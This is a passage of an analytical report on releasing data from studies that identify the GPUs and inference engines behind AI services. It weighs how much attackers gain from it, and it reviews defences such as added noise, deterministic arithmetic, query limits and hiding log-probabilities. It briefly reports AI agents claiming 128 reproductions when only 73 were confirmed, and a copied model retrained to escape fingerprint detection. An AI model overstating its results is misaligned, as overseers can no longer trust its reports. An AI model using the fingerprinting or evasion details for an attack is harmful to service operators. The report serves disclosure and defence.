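In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected party about a weakness and give it time to act before they publish. USENIX expects researchers to notify that party as soon as they discover a vulnerability, partly because attackers may find it independently. The researchers choose the deadline, and the affected party may ask for more time. Everyone else stays uninformed in the meantime, including small operators whom nobody thought to contact. The process fails if the affected party does nothing or has nothing to fix.

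For platform identification, the affected party is hard to identify. The hardware, the software and the operator's settings all contribute to the trace, so no single company can remove it. If Nvidia made the H100 round exactly as the A100 does, the inference engines would still differ. Operators are also unlikely to agree on one shared system, since their budgets, model sizes and speed requirements differ, as Wimbauer and colleagues point out.

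Other leaks from the same models do have someone who can fix them. Carlini and colleagues could warn particular companies before publishing, because each company controlled its own interface. The leak that Chen and Gong found also comes from floating-point rounding, but it occurs at a single step, which the maintainers of each engine can change.

USENIX suggests going through a coordinator, such as the US agency CISA, for weaknesses that affect many organizations. A coordinator could not correct floating-point arithmetic either, but it could advise operators to limit prompts and add noise. It could also advise them to assume that attackers already know which engine they run, and therefore to install security fixes quickly. Engine maintainers could build the limits and the noise into their software.

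Many of the operators who need this advice run open-source software on their own machines. No one has a complete list of them, so a warning that reached them all would in effect be public. A private notice period therefore has limited value. The researchers would also have to set its length in advance, because no fix will mark its end. The societal impact statement by Wimbauer and colleagues does not mention notifying anyone, so the paper was probably the first warning for most operators.

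### Applying the rules to a release

The decisions below are this report's application of the rules, mainly USENIX's, not a ruling by any conference. They assume that one team holds everything Zhang's and Wimbauer's groups collected, plus some logits from commercial services.

In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX asks authors to begin with the people and organizations their work could affect. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) include attackers on that list in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*. They give the example of their own tool for testing the networking software in embedded devices, which attackers could use to find unknown flaws in other products. For platform identification, the list would include customers, operators, engine maintainers, other researchers and attackers.

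| Part of the release | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions, settings and batch sizes | Publish | Nobody can repeat the study without them |
| Prompts used in the paper | Publish | Logits and responses are of little use without them |
| Collection code | Publish after a security check | USENIX expects code even when authors withhold data |
| Logits from open-weight models, labelled by GPU, number format and attention kernel | Publish | They disclose no model secrets and do not identify engines |
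| Text responses labelled by engine | Restrict for a fixed period, then publish | They could help an attacker choose which flaws to try |
| Trained classifiers | Treat like the data behind them | Anyone with the data can train them again |
| Full logits from closed models | Withhold, but publish summary figures | They can help others extract part of the model |
| Guesses about which engine a named company runs | Tell the company, but do not publish | They give an attacker the answer directly |

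Releasing the prompts could let a provider recognize them, send them to the advertised hardware, and run everything else on something cheaper. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) suggests how much this knowledge helps a cheat, although it concerns identifying models, not platforms. In its tests, someone who knew the exact prompts and the words they were meant to elicit could retrain a copied model to escape detection completely, while someone who knew only the general method rarely escaped. Auditors should therefore write new prompts for their own tests and keep them private. This needs no exception to the rules, because the published results would not depend on the private prompts.

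The collection code needs a security check because it starts servers and handles outside input, and other researchers will run it on their own machines. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites Rani and Rossow's study of 509 artifacts from leading security conferences. After filtering out false alarms, they judged that about 42 percent of the most common warnings from code-scanning tools pointed to potential security problems in practical use.

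The labelled logits can be made small enough to release. The method needs only the 256 highest logits for each token, and keeping only those reduces the earlier estimate of 280 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte. ACM CCS lets authors substitute a representative subset when a dataset is too large to host anonymously, and gives one gigabyte as an example of the limit.

The decision on the engine-labelled responses is the most open to dispute. The classifiers recognize vLLM but can't distinguish a vulnerable version from a fixed one, so a reviewer could reasonably find the risk too small to justify withholding the responses and order the team to publish them. A time limit makes the exception easier to defend. The committee could examine the responses in confidence, and the archive could make them public after, say, a year.

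Publishing the responses straight away without their engine labels would give only limited protection. An attacker could run the four engines on the cheapest of the three GPU types, label those responses, and train a classifier on them. Since engines are fairly easy to identify even with gaps in the reference data, the attacker could probably recover many of the missing labels without running all 30 systems. Meanwhile, honest readers could not check the published result for engines.

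Logits from commercial services also raise the question of consent. USENIX asks researchers who test live services to consider the burden on the provider and its other users, and to weigh the risks before breaking the terms of service. If a company serves an open-weight model without private changes, the team could publish the logits but not its guess about which engine the company uses. If the team finds that the GPU differs from the advertised one, it could publish that finding after giving the company a chance to respond, because customers have a direct interest in it and an attacker can't tell from the GPU type which engine's flaws to try.

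The team would keep two records on Zenodo, one public and one restricted. It could also keep a copy of the code on GitHub, where others can report bugs and suggest changes.

### Objections from both sides

People who favour full release can object that restrictions mostly burden honest outsiders. The volunteer who traced vLLM's poor score partly to Moonshot's own files did not have to ask Moonshot for the test requests. Under restricted access, a similar volunteer would have to explain the project and wait for an answer, and might be refused by the people whose work was in doubt. A determined attacker could invent a research project, get a copy from an approved reader, or rent the GPUs and follow the paper. Restricted access is more likely to stop someone with only a passing interest.

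The authors are also badly placed to judge requests. They cannot easily check who is asking, and if they approve someone who later attacks a service, their share of the blame is unclear. Davis and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty in security research, where harm may result from a chain of decisions by researchers, developers, operators and attackers. Authors who fear the blame may refuse everyone they do not know. A fixed release date avoids most of these problems because nobody has to judge requests, although honest readers have to wait.

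Others could use the public prompts, code and settings to rebuild the restricted responses, so people who favour withholding can object that the plan releases too much. But the rules leave little room to withhold these materials, because another group needs them to repeat the experiment. A team that considers them too dangerous to release has a reason not to publish the paper at all. Under USENIX's ethics guidelines, that is sometimes the right choice.

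Exceptions can also hide weak work. An author whose classifier performs badly on new data has an incentive to claim that sharing it would be a security risk. Working artifacts have been rare even without that excuse. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a survey of machine-learning papers at the four leading security conferences found artifacts for 40 percent, and only 44 percent of those ran, so about 18 percent of the papers had working code.

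Confidential review helps, but artifact committees do not always aim to confirm results. At a 2023 panel on the future of artifact evaluation in systems research, the panelists agreed that evaluators should ensure others can obtain and reuse an artifact, not check that the exact numbers match. A reviewer who confirms that a classifier runs may not notice that its test data came from the same machines as its training data.

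That is a real concern for the engine-labelled responses, because the perfect accuracy at temperature 0 has this weakness. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to examine the same responses that have the strongest case for restriction.

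## What the data gives an attacker beyond the paper

Supporters and opponents of releasing the data disagree about how much it would help an attacker. Anyone who wants to identify platforms can already read the paper, rent the same types of GPU and install the same engines. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond that.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework based on this idea for the dispute over open-weight models. An assessor first names the threat, including the attackers and their resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The assessor next estimates what the release adds, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. The researchers checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

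They also judged the marginal risk in two example cases. They considered it low for using open models to find software flaws, because attackers have long had automated tools for this and defenders can use the models too. They considered it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People skilled with image-editing software could already make such images, but open models let people without that skill make them of a particular person. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to include the skill an attacker needs as well as the money.

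According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with what is already available. Research on platform identification has the same gap. Wimbauer and colleagues name a threat and propose defences, but they don't compare fingerprinting with other ways of learning which engine a company runs, such as an error message, a job advertisement or a blog post by its engineers.

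The added risk of releasing data can depend on the baseline. Wimbauer's paper is already public, so the baseline for releasing its data includes everything a reader can do with the paper. For a team that has not published yet, most of the added risk probably lies in the paper, from which attackers would learn that the method works and how to carry it out. Comparing each release only with the one before can also mislead. The code may add little to the paper, the data little to the code and the classifier little to the data, even if together they would help a beginner a great deal.

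### The cost of collecting the data again

At the earlier estimate of $3 per platform, data for all 18 platforms in Zhang and colleagues' largest language-model experiment would cost $54. That works out to $50 per million tokens, which was a high price even for 2024. At $1 per million, the same data would cost about $1.

These prices, however, are for tokens bought from a service, which come without reliable hardware labels, so someone building reference data has to rent machines of known type. Kapoor and colleagues cite a cloud price of $1.80 per GPU-hour in February 2024, in an estimate for 80-gigabyte A100s. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, uses a rate of $2 per hour for the newer H100 in its cost totals. That is an accounting rate, not a quote from a rental company, but it is a reasonable basis for an estimate.

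At a slow 30 tokens per second, the 60,000 tokens for one platform take 33 minutes. All 18 platforms would take ten hours and cost about $20 at the H100 rate. Larger models need more GPUs, but the cost is still small. Zhang's group ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama on four kinds of server with 22 GPUs in total. Running each server for half an hour in each of two number formats takes 22 GPU-hours, or $44.

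The text-only method needs far more output. Wimbauer and colleagues sent 6,950 prompts to each of 30 systems, for a total of 208,500 responses for one model at temperature 0. At temperatures above 0, they kept only the most useful prompts but collected 768 responses to each from every system for training. With 113 prompts, the smallest number they report, each temperature requires about 87,000 responses per system, or 2.6 million for all 30.

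The cost of those responses depends mainly on their length. Most of the prompts need only a word or a number in reply, but a hundred need long repetitions, so 20 tokens is a plausible average. A model that writes out its reasoning could easily average 500. The table is based on the assumptions that the GPUs produce 1,000 tokens per second, a modest rate for a small model answering many requests at once, and that every GPU costs $2 per hour.

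| Data for one model on 30 systems | Responses | Cost at 20 tokens each | Cost at 500 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,950 prompts, temperature 0 | 208,500 | $2 | $58 |
| 113 prompts, one higher temperature | 2.6 million | $29 | $723 |

The actual cost would be higher because the estimates leave out the time spent processing prompts, loading models and recovering from failed runs. Even ten times the smallest estimates would still be a small amount. Replacing all of Wimbauer's data collected at temperatures above zero, which covers three models at three temperatures, might cost a few hundred to several thousand dollars, but an attacker with one target needs only one model at one temperature.

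Labour probably costs more than computing. Only 10 of the 24 possible pairings of engine and attention backend worked, and the researchers had to use models that all four engines supported, which ruled out the most recent ones. If each pairing took a day to install and test, the work would take two weeks. An attacker who only wants to identify the engine can skip much of this by running each engine with one backend on one type of GPU, though the classifier would be less reliable on other hardware.

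### What each part of a release saves

The table follows an attacker who wants to use the text-only method. Each row adds something to what the rows above it provide.

| What is public | What the attacker still has to do | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Write the prompts and programs, install the engines, collect responses, train a classifier, query the target | |
| Code and full prompt set | Rent GPUs, collect responses, train a classifier, query the target | Days or weeks of skilled work |
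| Labelled responses | Train a classifier, query the target | A few dollars to several hundred |
| Trained classifier | Query the target | Minutes of computing |

The code would save an attacker the most work, assuming that it includes working scripts for starting each engine. Once the code is public, withholding the data mainly forces an attacker to pay for some GPU time. The classifier adds almost nothing for anyone who can train one, since the reference data for one model at temperature 0 is 30 rows of 6,950 numbers. It could matter more to someone who can't, as the open image models did. But that person would still need to know how to exploit a flaw in the engine, and people who can do that can usually train a random forest.

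Whatever is released, an attacker still has to query the target. Identifying every component at temperature 0 takes at least 113 well-chosen prompts, and sometimes several hundred. Above zero, the attacker has to repeat each prompt 10 to 20 times before the gains level off, so even the smallest set requires roughly 1,100 to 2,300 requests. A provider's limits on requests therefore work equally well against an attacker who downloaded the classifier and one who built it.

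The researchers found the 113 prompts only after running all 6,950. With a list of them, an attacker could collect 3,390 responses at temperature 0 instead of 208,500, and could send the target a sixtieth as many requests. The saving in money is trivial, but sending fewer requests makes the attack harder to notice. Anyone with the labelled responses can work out the list, so it makes sense to treat it like those responses and not like the full prompt set, which other researchers need to repeat the selection.

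An attacker gets all these savings only if the released data matches the target. If the target runs a model other than Wimbauer's three, the attacker would have to collect new responses and would benefit only from the code and prompts. Even the short list might not suit that model, since the most useful prompts vary by model.

### How quickly the data goes out of date

Reference data can stop matching a service when the operator changes the model, the software, the GPU or the settings. In tests by Wimbauer's group, a mismatch in temperature lowered accuracy sharply, while an unfamiliar batch size lowered it much less.

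Neither group followed its platforms through a series of updates, so the effect of time is unknown. Some updates may leave a fingerprint intact, as a change of CUDA version did in Zhang's test of an image model. Measuring ageing properly would mean training on one release of an engine and testing on the next several. The experiment would take few resources, and its result would help decide how long any delay in releasing data should last.

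The indirect evidence is mixed. The changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in commercial services average roughly one per endpoint every 20 months, but they counted only very large shifts in the logprobs. An engine update could shift the logprobs by far less than their threshold and still alter the rounding, which would spoil a classifier that relies on the last digits.

Engines change much faster. The vLLM project fixed one of the flaws discussed earlier in version 0.14.1 and another, published 52 days later, in version 0.18.0. Wimbauer's group used version 0.15.0 in a paper that cites figures from May 2026, so its vLLM data was several releases behind when the paper appeared.

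Servers that are updated promptly may stop matching the old reference data, and they also have the latest fixes. Attackers' most likely victims are the servers still running version 0.15.0, which match the data exactly and lack every later fix. The data could therefore remain useful against neglected servers long after it stops working on well-run ones. For the same reason, waiting a year before publishing the data would protect some vulnerable operators less than the pace of new software releases suggests.

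With small repairs, an attacker could run the code on a new model or a new version of vLLM and produce fresh data. Over several years, the code could therefore be much more useful to an attacker than any one dataset collected with it.

### AI agents that rebuild research

Withholding the code protects providers only as long as rewriting it takes skilled work, and AI agents increasingly do such work. Several groups measured how well agents do it in 2026, and their results differed considerably.

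Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose one result from each paper in advance, and an agent succeeded if it ran its own experiment and obtained that result within a stated tolerance. They grouped the papers by what each paper's authors had released.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
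| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code, with the necessary data public | 15% |

The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the first group but only 4 of 33 in the last, so missing code is evidently still an obstacle. The most common mistake was implementing the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Build and dependency failures were a smaller problem, accounting for 24 of the 400 attempts.

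These rates probably understate what an attacker could do. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest models were not tested. An attacker also doesn't need to match a published figure, because a classifier somewhat worse than Wimbauer's would still be useful. Among papers with code but no trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced 27 percent but reached at least a partial result on 67 percent.

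Failed attempts are also cheap, since the average run cost $12.21. Agents succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts on papers without code, so if those runs cost about as much as the others, each success cost roughly $120. It is generally hard to tell which attempts succeeded, and the agents claimed 128 reproductions when grading confirmed only 73. But an attacker building a platform classifier can tell, because they know which engine each rented machine runs and can test the classifier on fresh responses from those machines.

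Agents do far better when they have a paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code and data for 39 tasks. The best agent solved them all, and the next four solved 97.4 percent. The comparison with the 41 percent above is not fair, because these tasks came from papers whose code was already known to run, and the agents included strong models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a small randomized trial with 20 other papers, people working with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce a result as people working alone.

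Developers are also training agents for this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour, a seventh of an H200 GPU, and a paper with one results figure removed, and asked them to recreate the figure from their own experiments. Their agent, Faraday, is a model with only 27 billion parameters that directs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. It outperformed both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 percent of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. The scores measure the quality of each attempt, not how often an agent fully succeeded.

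In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), published in November, newer models had to write their own inference engines instead of installing existing ones. The engines by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol earned $11.52 and $9.70 per GPU-hour on the benchmark's measure, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, though six of the eleven engines scored zero. An agent that can write an engine faster or cheaper than SGLang can very likely install SGLang and record its outputs. The same ability could make public reference data less useful if operators begin to serve models on private engines that an attacker cannot copy.

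None of these results shows how likely an agent is to reproduce a platform-identification study. But such a study uses downloadable models, open-source engines, a public set of yes/no questions and a standard classifier, and it doesn't require training a language model. An agent would probably find it easier to reproduce than many of the papers in these tests, apart from having to rent several types of GPU.

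### What is still worth withholding

Releasing the labelled logits adds almost no risk. An attacker could rebuild them for tens of dollars, and in Zhang's main experiments they don't identify the engine. The text responses at temperature 0 do identify it, but they are nearly as cheap to replace. Once the code is public, restricting either would inconvenience honest readers and delay a capable attacker by at most a few days.

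The responses collected at temperatures above 0 are the best candidates for delayed release, because they take the most computing to replace and many chat services run at such temperatures. But by the estimates above, they would save an attacker with one target at most several hundred dollars, and identification is less reliable than at temperature 0. The case for restricting engine-labelled data is therefore weaker than it would appear from the vulnerability scores alone. Withholding the code would slow attackers more, but it would also damage reproducibility the most, and agents are making it less effective.

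A low marginal risk doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework can't be used to weigh risks against benefits or to account for unforeseen dangers. Low rebuilding costs also weaken one of the main arguments for release. If an attacker can rebuild the data for $20, a university group that only wants to know whether an A100 and an H100 differ can also collect its own logits.

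However, new logits cannot replace the originals for an exact comparison. In 76 of the runs by Salunkhe and colleagues, an agent carried out the experiment faithfully but its result did not match the published figure. They could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or random seeds and different hardware had shifted the result. A researcher who repeats a platform-identification study and gets a different accuracy faces the same problem, and needs the original outputs to solve it. An attacker can do without them, because recent data from the current version of vLLM is usually more useful than the exact numbers behind a published table.

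## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers and honest users can both rebuild the reference data cheaply, so cost alone doesn't show which side gains more from a release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the answer depends largely on whether defenders can act on what they learn.

They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

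Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were adopting conclusions from computer security along with its vocabulary. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' machines install it automatically. Attackers would often have found the flaw anyway. Other fields lack some of these advantages. Locksmiths called a researcher irresponsible for publishing, in 2003, a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing every lock by hand.

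Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection helps only partly. The developers of Grover, a model built to generate fake news, found that after a detector filtered out the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with reasoning and examples but do not count attacks before and after publication. They also consider only the security benefits of publishing, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing for other reasons.

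Platform identification does not exploit anyone's habits, so concerns about AI that does so don't apply to it. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers still matters, and the answer depends on the threat. If a provider cheats by using cheaper GPUs, the customer is the defender and can use the fingerprint to detect the switch, so reference data is useful immediately. If an outsider wants to learn which engine a company runs, the operator is the defender, and publication helps only if the operator can hide the platform. Anything that hides it from the outsider will also hide it from the customer.

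### Adding noise

Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the logits, which takes almost no computing. The flips would have to be fairly large, because changing only the last few bits would not hide the differences between GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares three language models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16, the gap between the two highest logits typically differed by 0.063 from one GPU to another. 32-bit logprobs between −1 and −2 are spaced about 0.00000012 apart, so a difference of 0.063 is about half a million steps.

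A provider could add larger noise to the logprobs it reports while still choosing each token from the exact values. This wouldn't change the text customers get, so it wouldn't hinder methods that use only text. Against those methods, Wimbauer and colleagues propose adding enough noise to the model's parameters or input to make the answers to several of their yes/no questions unstable. They think this is acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical decisions or safety-critical control. It would also cause problems for code-generation tools and agents that rely on getting the same output twice.

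Neither group reports a test of these defences, but the experiments at different temperatures give some idea of how well noise would work. Sampling can itself be written as adding noise to the logits and taking the highest result:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution. This gives exactly the same probabilities as the temperature formula at the start of the report, so an operator who adds such noise to a service running at temperature 0 has only raised the temperature. With matching reference data, Wimbauer's classifiers still identified the engine about three times in four at a temperature of 0.9, so noise strong enough to make a chatbot's answers vary freely may not hide its engine.

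Fixed noise might work better, because repeating a question would not average it out. For example, an operator could make one small, secret change to the model's weights. Each question would still get a consistent answer, but reference data from the published weights would match less well, so an attacker would need more different questions, not more repetitions of the same ones. However, a customer's audit might correctly report that the model had been altered.

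An operator could also change the hidden system prompt. The template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, and in the three-GPU study this alone produced different text on up to 37.6 percent of problems when a test ran past midnight. A random string in the hidden prompt of every request could disrupt comparisons in the same way. However, engines save work by storing their results for text that many requests share, and they can't reuse anything that comes after the random string. The saving is large, as OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.10 per million stored ones. Putting the string at the end of the hidden prompt could keep most of the saving, though nobody has tested how well this would work against a fingerprint.

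### Changing the arithmetic

Operators could instead try to remove the rounding differences that cause the trace. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 configurations (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes). One reasoning model's text diverged between configurations on more than 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems in BF16 and on 2.2 percent in FP32.

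Full FP32 takes twice the memory and time. The researchers therefore developed LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged.

ReproFuse, introduced in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also adds numbers in a fixed order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. It avoids tensor cores, whose rounding varies between GPU generations, and uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction that gives the same result on all three GPUs. The table compares the methods. The "logit gap" is the difference between the two highest logits.

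| Measurement | BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with different text on at least two of the three GPUs | 31–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| Typical difference in logit gap, A100 against L40S | 0.063 (all pairs) | 0.000018 | 0 |
| Typical difference in logit gap, H100 against the others | 0.063 (all pairs) | 0.000036 | 0.0000079 |
| Tokens with exactly the same gap, A100 against L40S | Not given | 4.0% | 98.4% |
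| Tokens with exactly the same gap, H100 against the others | Not given | 2.3% | 9.6% |

LayerCast removes nearly all the differences from the text but leaves them in the logits, where they are smaller but almost always present. A classifier that uses exact logprobs might therefore still work, though the study didn't include one.

Text-only identification would become much harder under LayerCast. Two GPUs choose different tokens only when the difference between their logits is large enough, and in the right direction, to reverse the order of the top two. For small $x$, the share of tokens with a gap below $x$ between the two highest logits was between $0.06x$ and $0.17x$, depending on the model. At those rates, 5,000 questions with one-word answers would include about 10 to 27 that separate two GPUs in BF16, but probably none under LayerCast. The rates come from answers to mathematics and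 science problems, so they could differ for yes/no questions. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for better questions. Roughly one in several hundred thousand would have a small enough gap, so the search would be long but possible.

With ReproFuse, the A100 and the L40S gave identical logit gaps at every token compared for two of the three models, which would put them in one equivalence class by this test. If so, a customer could not use the logits to catch a provider who advertised one GPU and used the other. The H100 stayed distinguishable because ReproFuse does not control the attention routine and some other steps.

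ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it doesn't use tensor cores, which are the H100's main advantage. Without them, most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100, so an operator who bought H100s for their speed would have little reason to adopt ReproFuse. The tests all used one engine, vLLM, so they don't show that ReproFuse would make it harder for an attacker to tell vLLM from SGLang.

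Making results repeatable on each GPU could make identification easier, because different types of GPU would still give different results. Thinking Machines proposed doing this with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share a batch. Willison notes that the company released code for them and showed it running a Qwen model repeatably under vLLM.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted deterministic inference. In one test, 50 trials with mixed batches produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was 34 percent slower on average with two of the attention backends, so a service that needs 100 GPUs would need about 134. Thinking Machines had reported a 61.5 percent slowdown for its own version. LMSYS recommended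 the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to reduce the slowdown to below 20 percent.

In the three-GPU study, differences between batches changed the text in up to 25 percent of comparisons on a single GPU in BF16. Batch-invariant routines would remove this noise for a tester but leave the differences between GPUs. They probably also leave the differences between attention backends, since SGLang's developers modified each backend differently.

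SGLang's new mode also accepts a random seed with each request, so repeating a request with the same seed gives the same answer even above temperature 0. If an operator lets customers set the seed, a tester could collect reference data with the same seed and perhaps recover the near-perfect accuracy seen at temperature 0. Nobody appears to have tried this, but an operator who turns on repeatable outputs for honest customers may also make the platform easier to identify.

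### Limiting requests

Wimbauer and colleagues regard limits on the number and length of prompts as the easiest defence to deploy, because they don't affect the quality of the answers. But a length limit would do little to protect a service running Llama-3.2, since nearly all the useful prompts for that model are short yes/no questions.

A limit on the number of queries has to allow for ordinary use. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the maximum for its Decisions interface, which returns short structured answers, to 400 questions per request. It is therefore not unusual for a customer to send hundreds of short questions, and a fingerprint at temperature 0 may need no more than that.

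### Hiding log-probabilities

Large AI companies have mostly chosen to reveal less. After Carlini and colleagues used logprobs and the bias setting to extract part of OpenAI's models, OpenAI changed its interface in March 2024 so that a customer's bias no longer affected the logprobs it returned. Customers could still see logprobs for the most likely tokens but could no longer use the bias to reveal those of other tokens.

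OpenAI has since withdrawn logprobs entirely from many models. According to a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, its reasoning models have lacked them since the first, o1-preview. Some later models did return them in part. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in about March 2026 and got the logprob of the chosen token from all of them. Requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error on most of the models, which may have been a fault rather than a policy. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, but gives no reason.

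Google instead expanded access to logprobs for a time. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025, as a way for developers to see which words the model had considered. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to two later preview models had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models, and asked Google whether this was a bug or intentional.

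Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for logprobs. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's guide to the interface.

Forcing a high temperature makes text-only identification harder, and hiding logprobs rules out Zhang and colleagues' method. But the companies that impose these restrictions run private software, which already largely protects them from platform identification, so the restrictions do more to prevent the extraction of model details. If operators of open-weight models hide logprobs, an attacker can still use the text for identification.

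The restrictions have made other people's work harder. The 2024 change broke the code of a researcher studying what language models can infer about the author of a text. In an online discussion, the researcher complained that OpenAI had not announced the change properly and said they had heard of no attempt to steal weights that it would have prevented. On reflection, they somewhat endorsed publishing the weakness. A developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had spent almost a year trying to use Gemini's logprobs for several projects, and reported that access came and went and changed form between software versions.

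Many developers use logprobs to measure a model's confidence. One request can show that a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 rather than 0.99. Without logprobs, a developer would need about 100 answers to estimate the 0.51 to within roughly 0.05. Monitoring a service for unannounced changes also becomes more expensive without logprobs, because Chauvin and colleagues' cheapest method reads them. Their alternative uses tied tokens at temperature 0, so it won't work on models that reject low temperatures.

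OpenAI's response in 2024 fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account fairly well. The company controlled the interface and could fix the problem in one place, so publication led to a defence. But honest users lost something because of that defence, and a comparison of attackers with defenders leaves out their loss.

### Fingerprints and exploits

Supporters of publishing exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws, argue that it lets operators test their own systems and puts pressure on software makers to fix the flaws. Critics object that many attackers can run an exploit they could not have written. The table applies some of the questions in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to an ordinary software flaw and to a platform fingerprint.

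| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Platform fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Yes, by following the published method |
| Is it enough for an attack? | Sometimes, if a working exploit is public | No, the attacker also needs a flaw in the engine |
| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Usually, with a patch | They can mask it, at a cost |
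| Who has to act? | The software's maker, then users through updates | Each operator, perhaps with help from engine developers |

The difference in the second row makes a fingerprint less dangerous than an exploit, but the differences in the last two rows make it harder to defend against. Installing security fixes is still a better use of an operator's effort than masking the platform, because masking leaves the flaw in place, reduces speed or accuracy, and may not work.

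AI could make the period before a fix more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI was offering approved security teams a model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, for reproducing vulnerabilities and checking that exploits work. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which can also verify fixes. OpenAI restricts access to these models and gives no figures for how much time they save, but an attacker with a similar model could presumably turn a published flaw into a working exploit sooner.

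Suppose operators take 25 days to install a fix, about as long as Red Hat took to release corrected builds after the vLLM image flaw became public. An attacker who needs 20 days to write an exploit then has five days to use it, while one who needs a single day has 24. An attacker who has already used fingerprinting to list services that run vLLM can use all of that time. But AI could also speed up fixes, and easy automated attacks would give attackers less reason to identify an engine before trying to break in.

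Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wimbauer and colleagues describe a real attack in which someone used a model's outputs to identify the platform. Wimbauer's group bases its warning on published flaws in the engines. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the prompts look like ordinary questions and a victim investigating a break-in would have little reason to suspect them. Still, the harm to operators is hypothetical, whereas audits have already found services whose outputs differ from those of the models they advertise.

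Operators also already have the most useful part of the warning from the published papers, which is that their outputs can reveal the engine. Reference data would add a way to test a defence. An operator who adds noise needs outputs from other platforms to check whether a classifier can still identify the right one, and a small company may not have the GPUs or staff to collect them. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favour defence by preparing defensive tools and advice to go with it. For platform identification, that could mean publishing the classifier with a script that measures how much noise a service needs before the classifier fails.

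An attacker could use the same script to find out how many more queries to send, but could also measure that on rented machines without it. An operator choosing between adding noise and limiting the query rate currently has no published figures to base the choice on.
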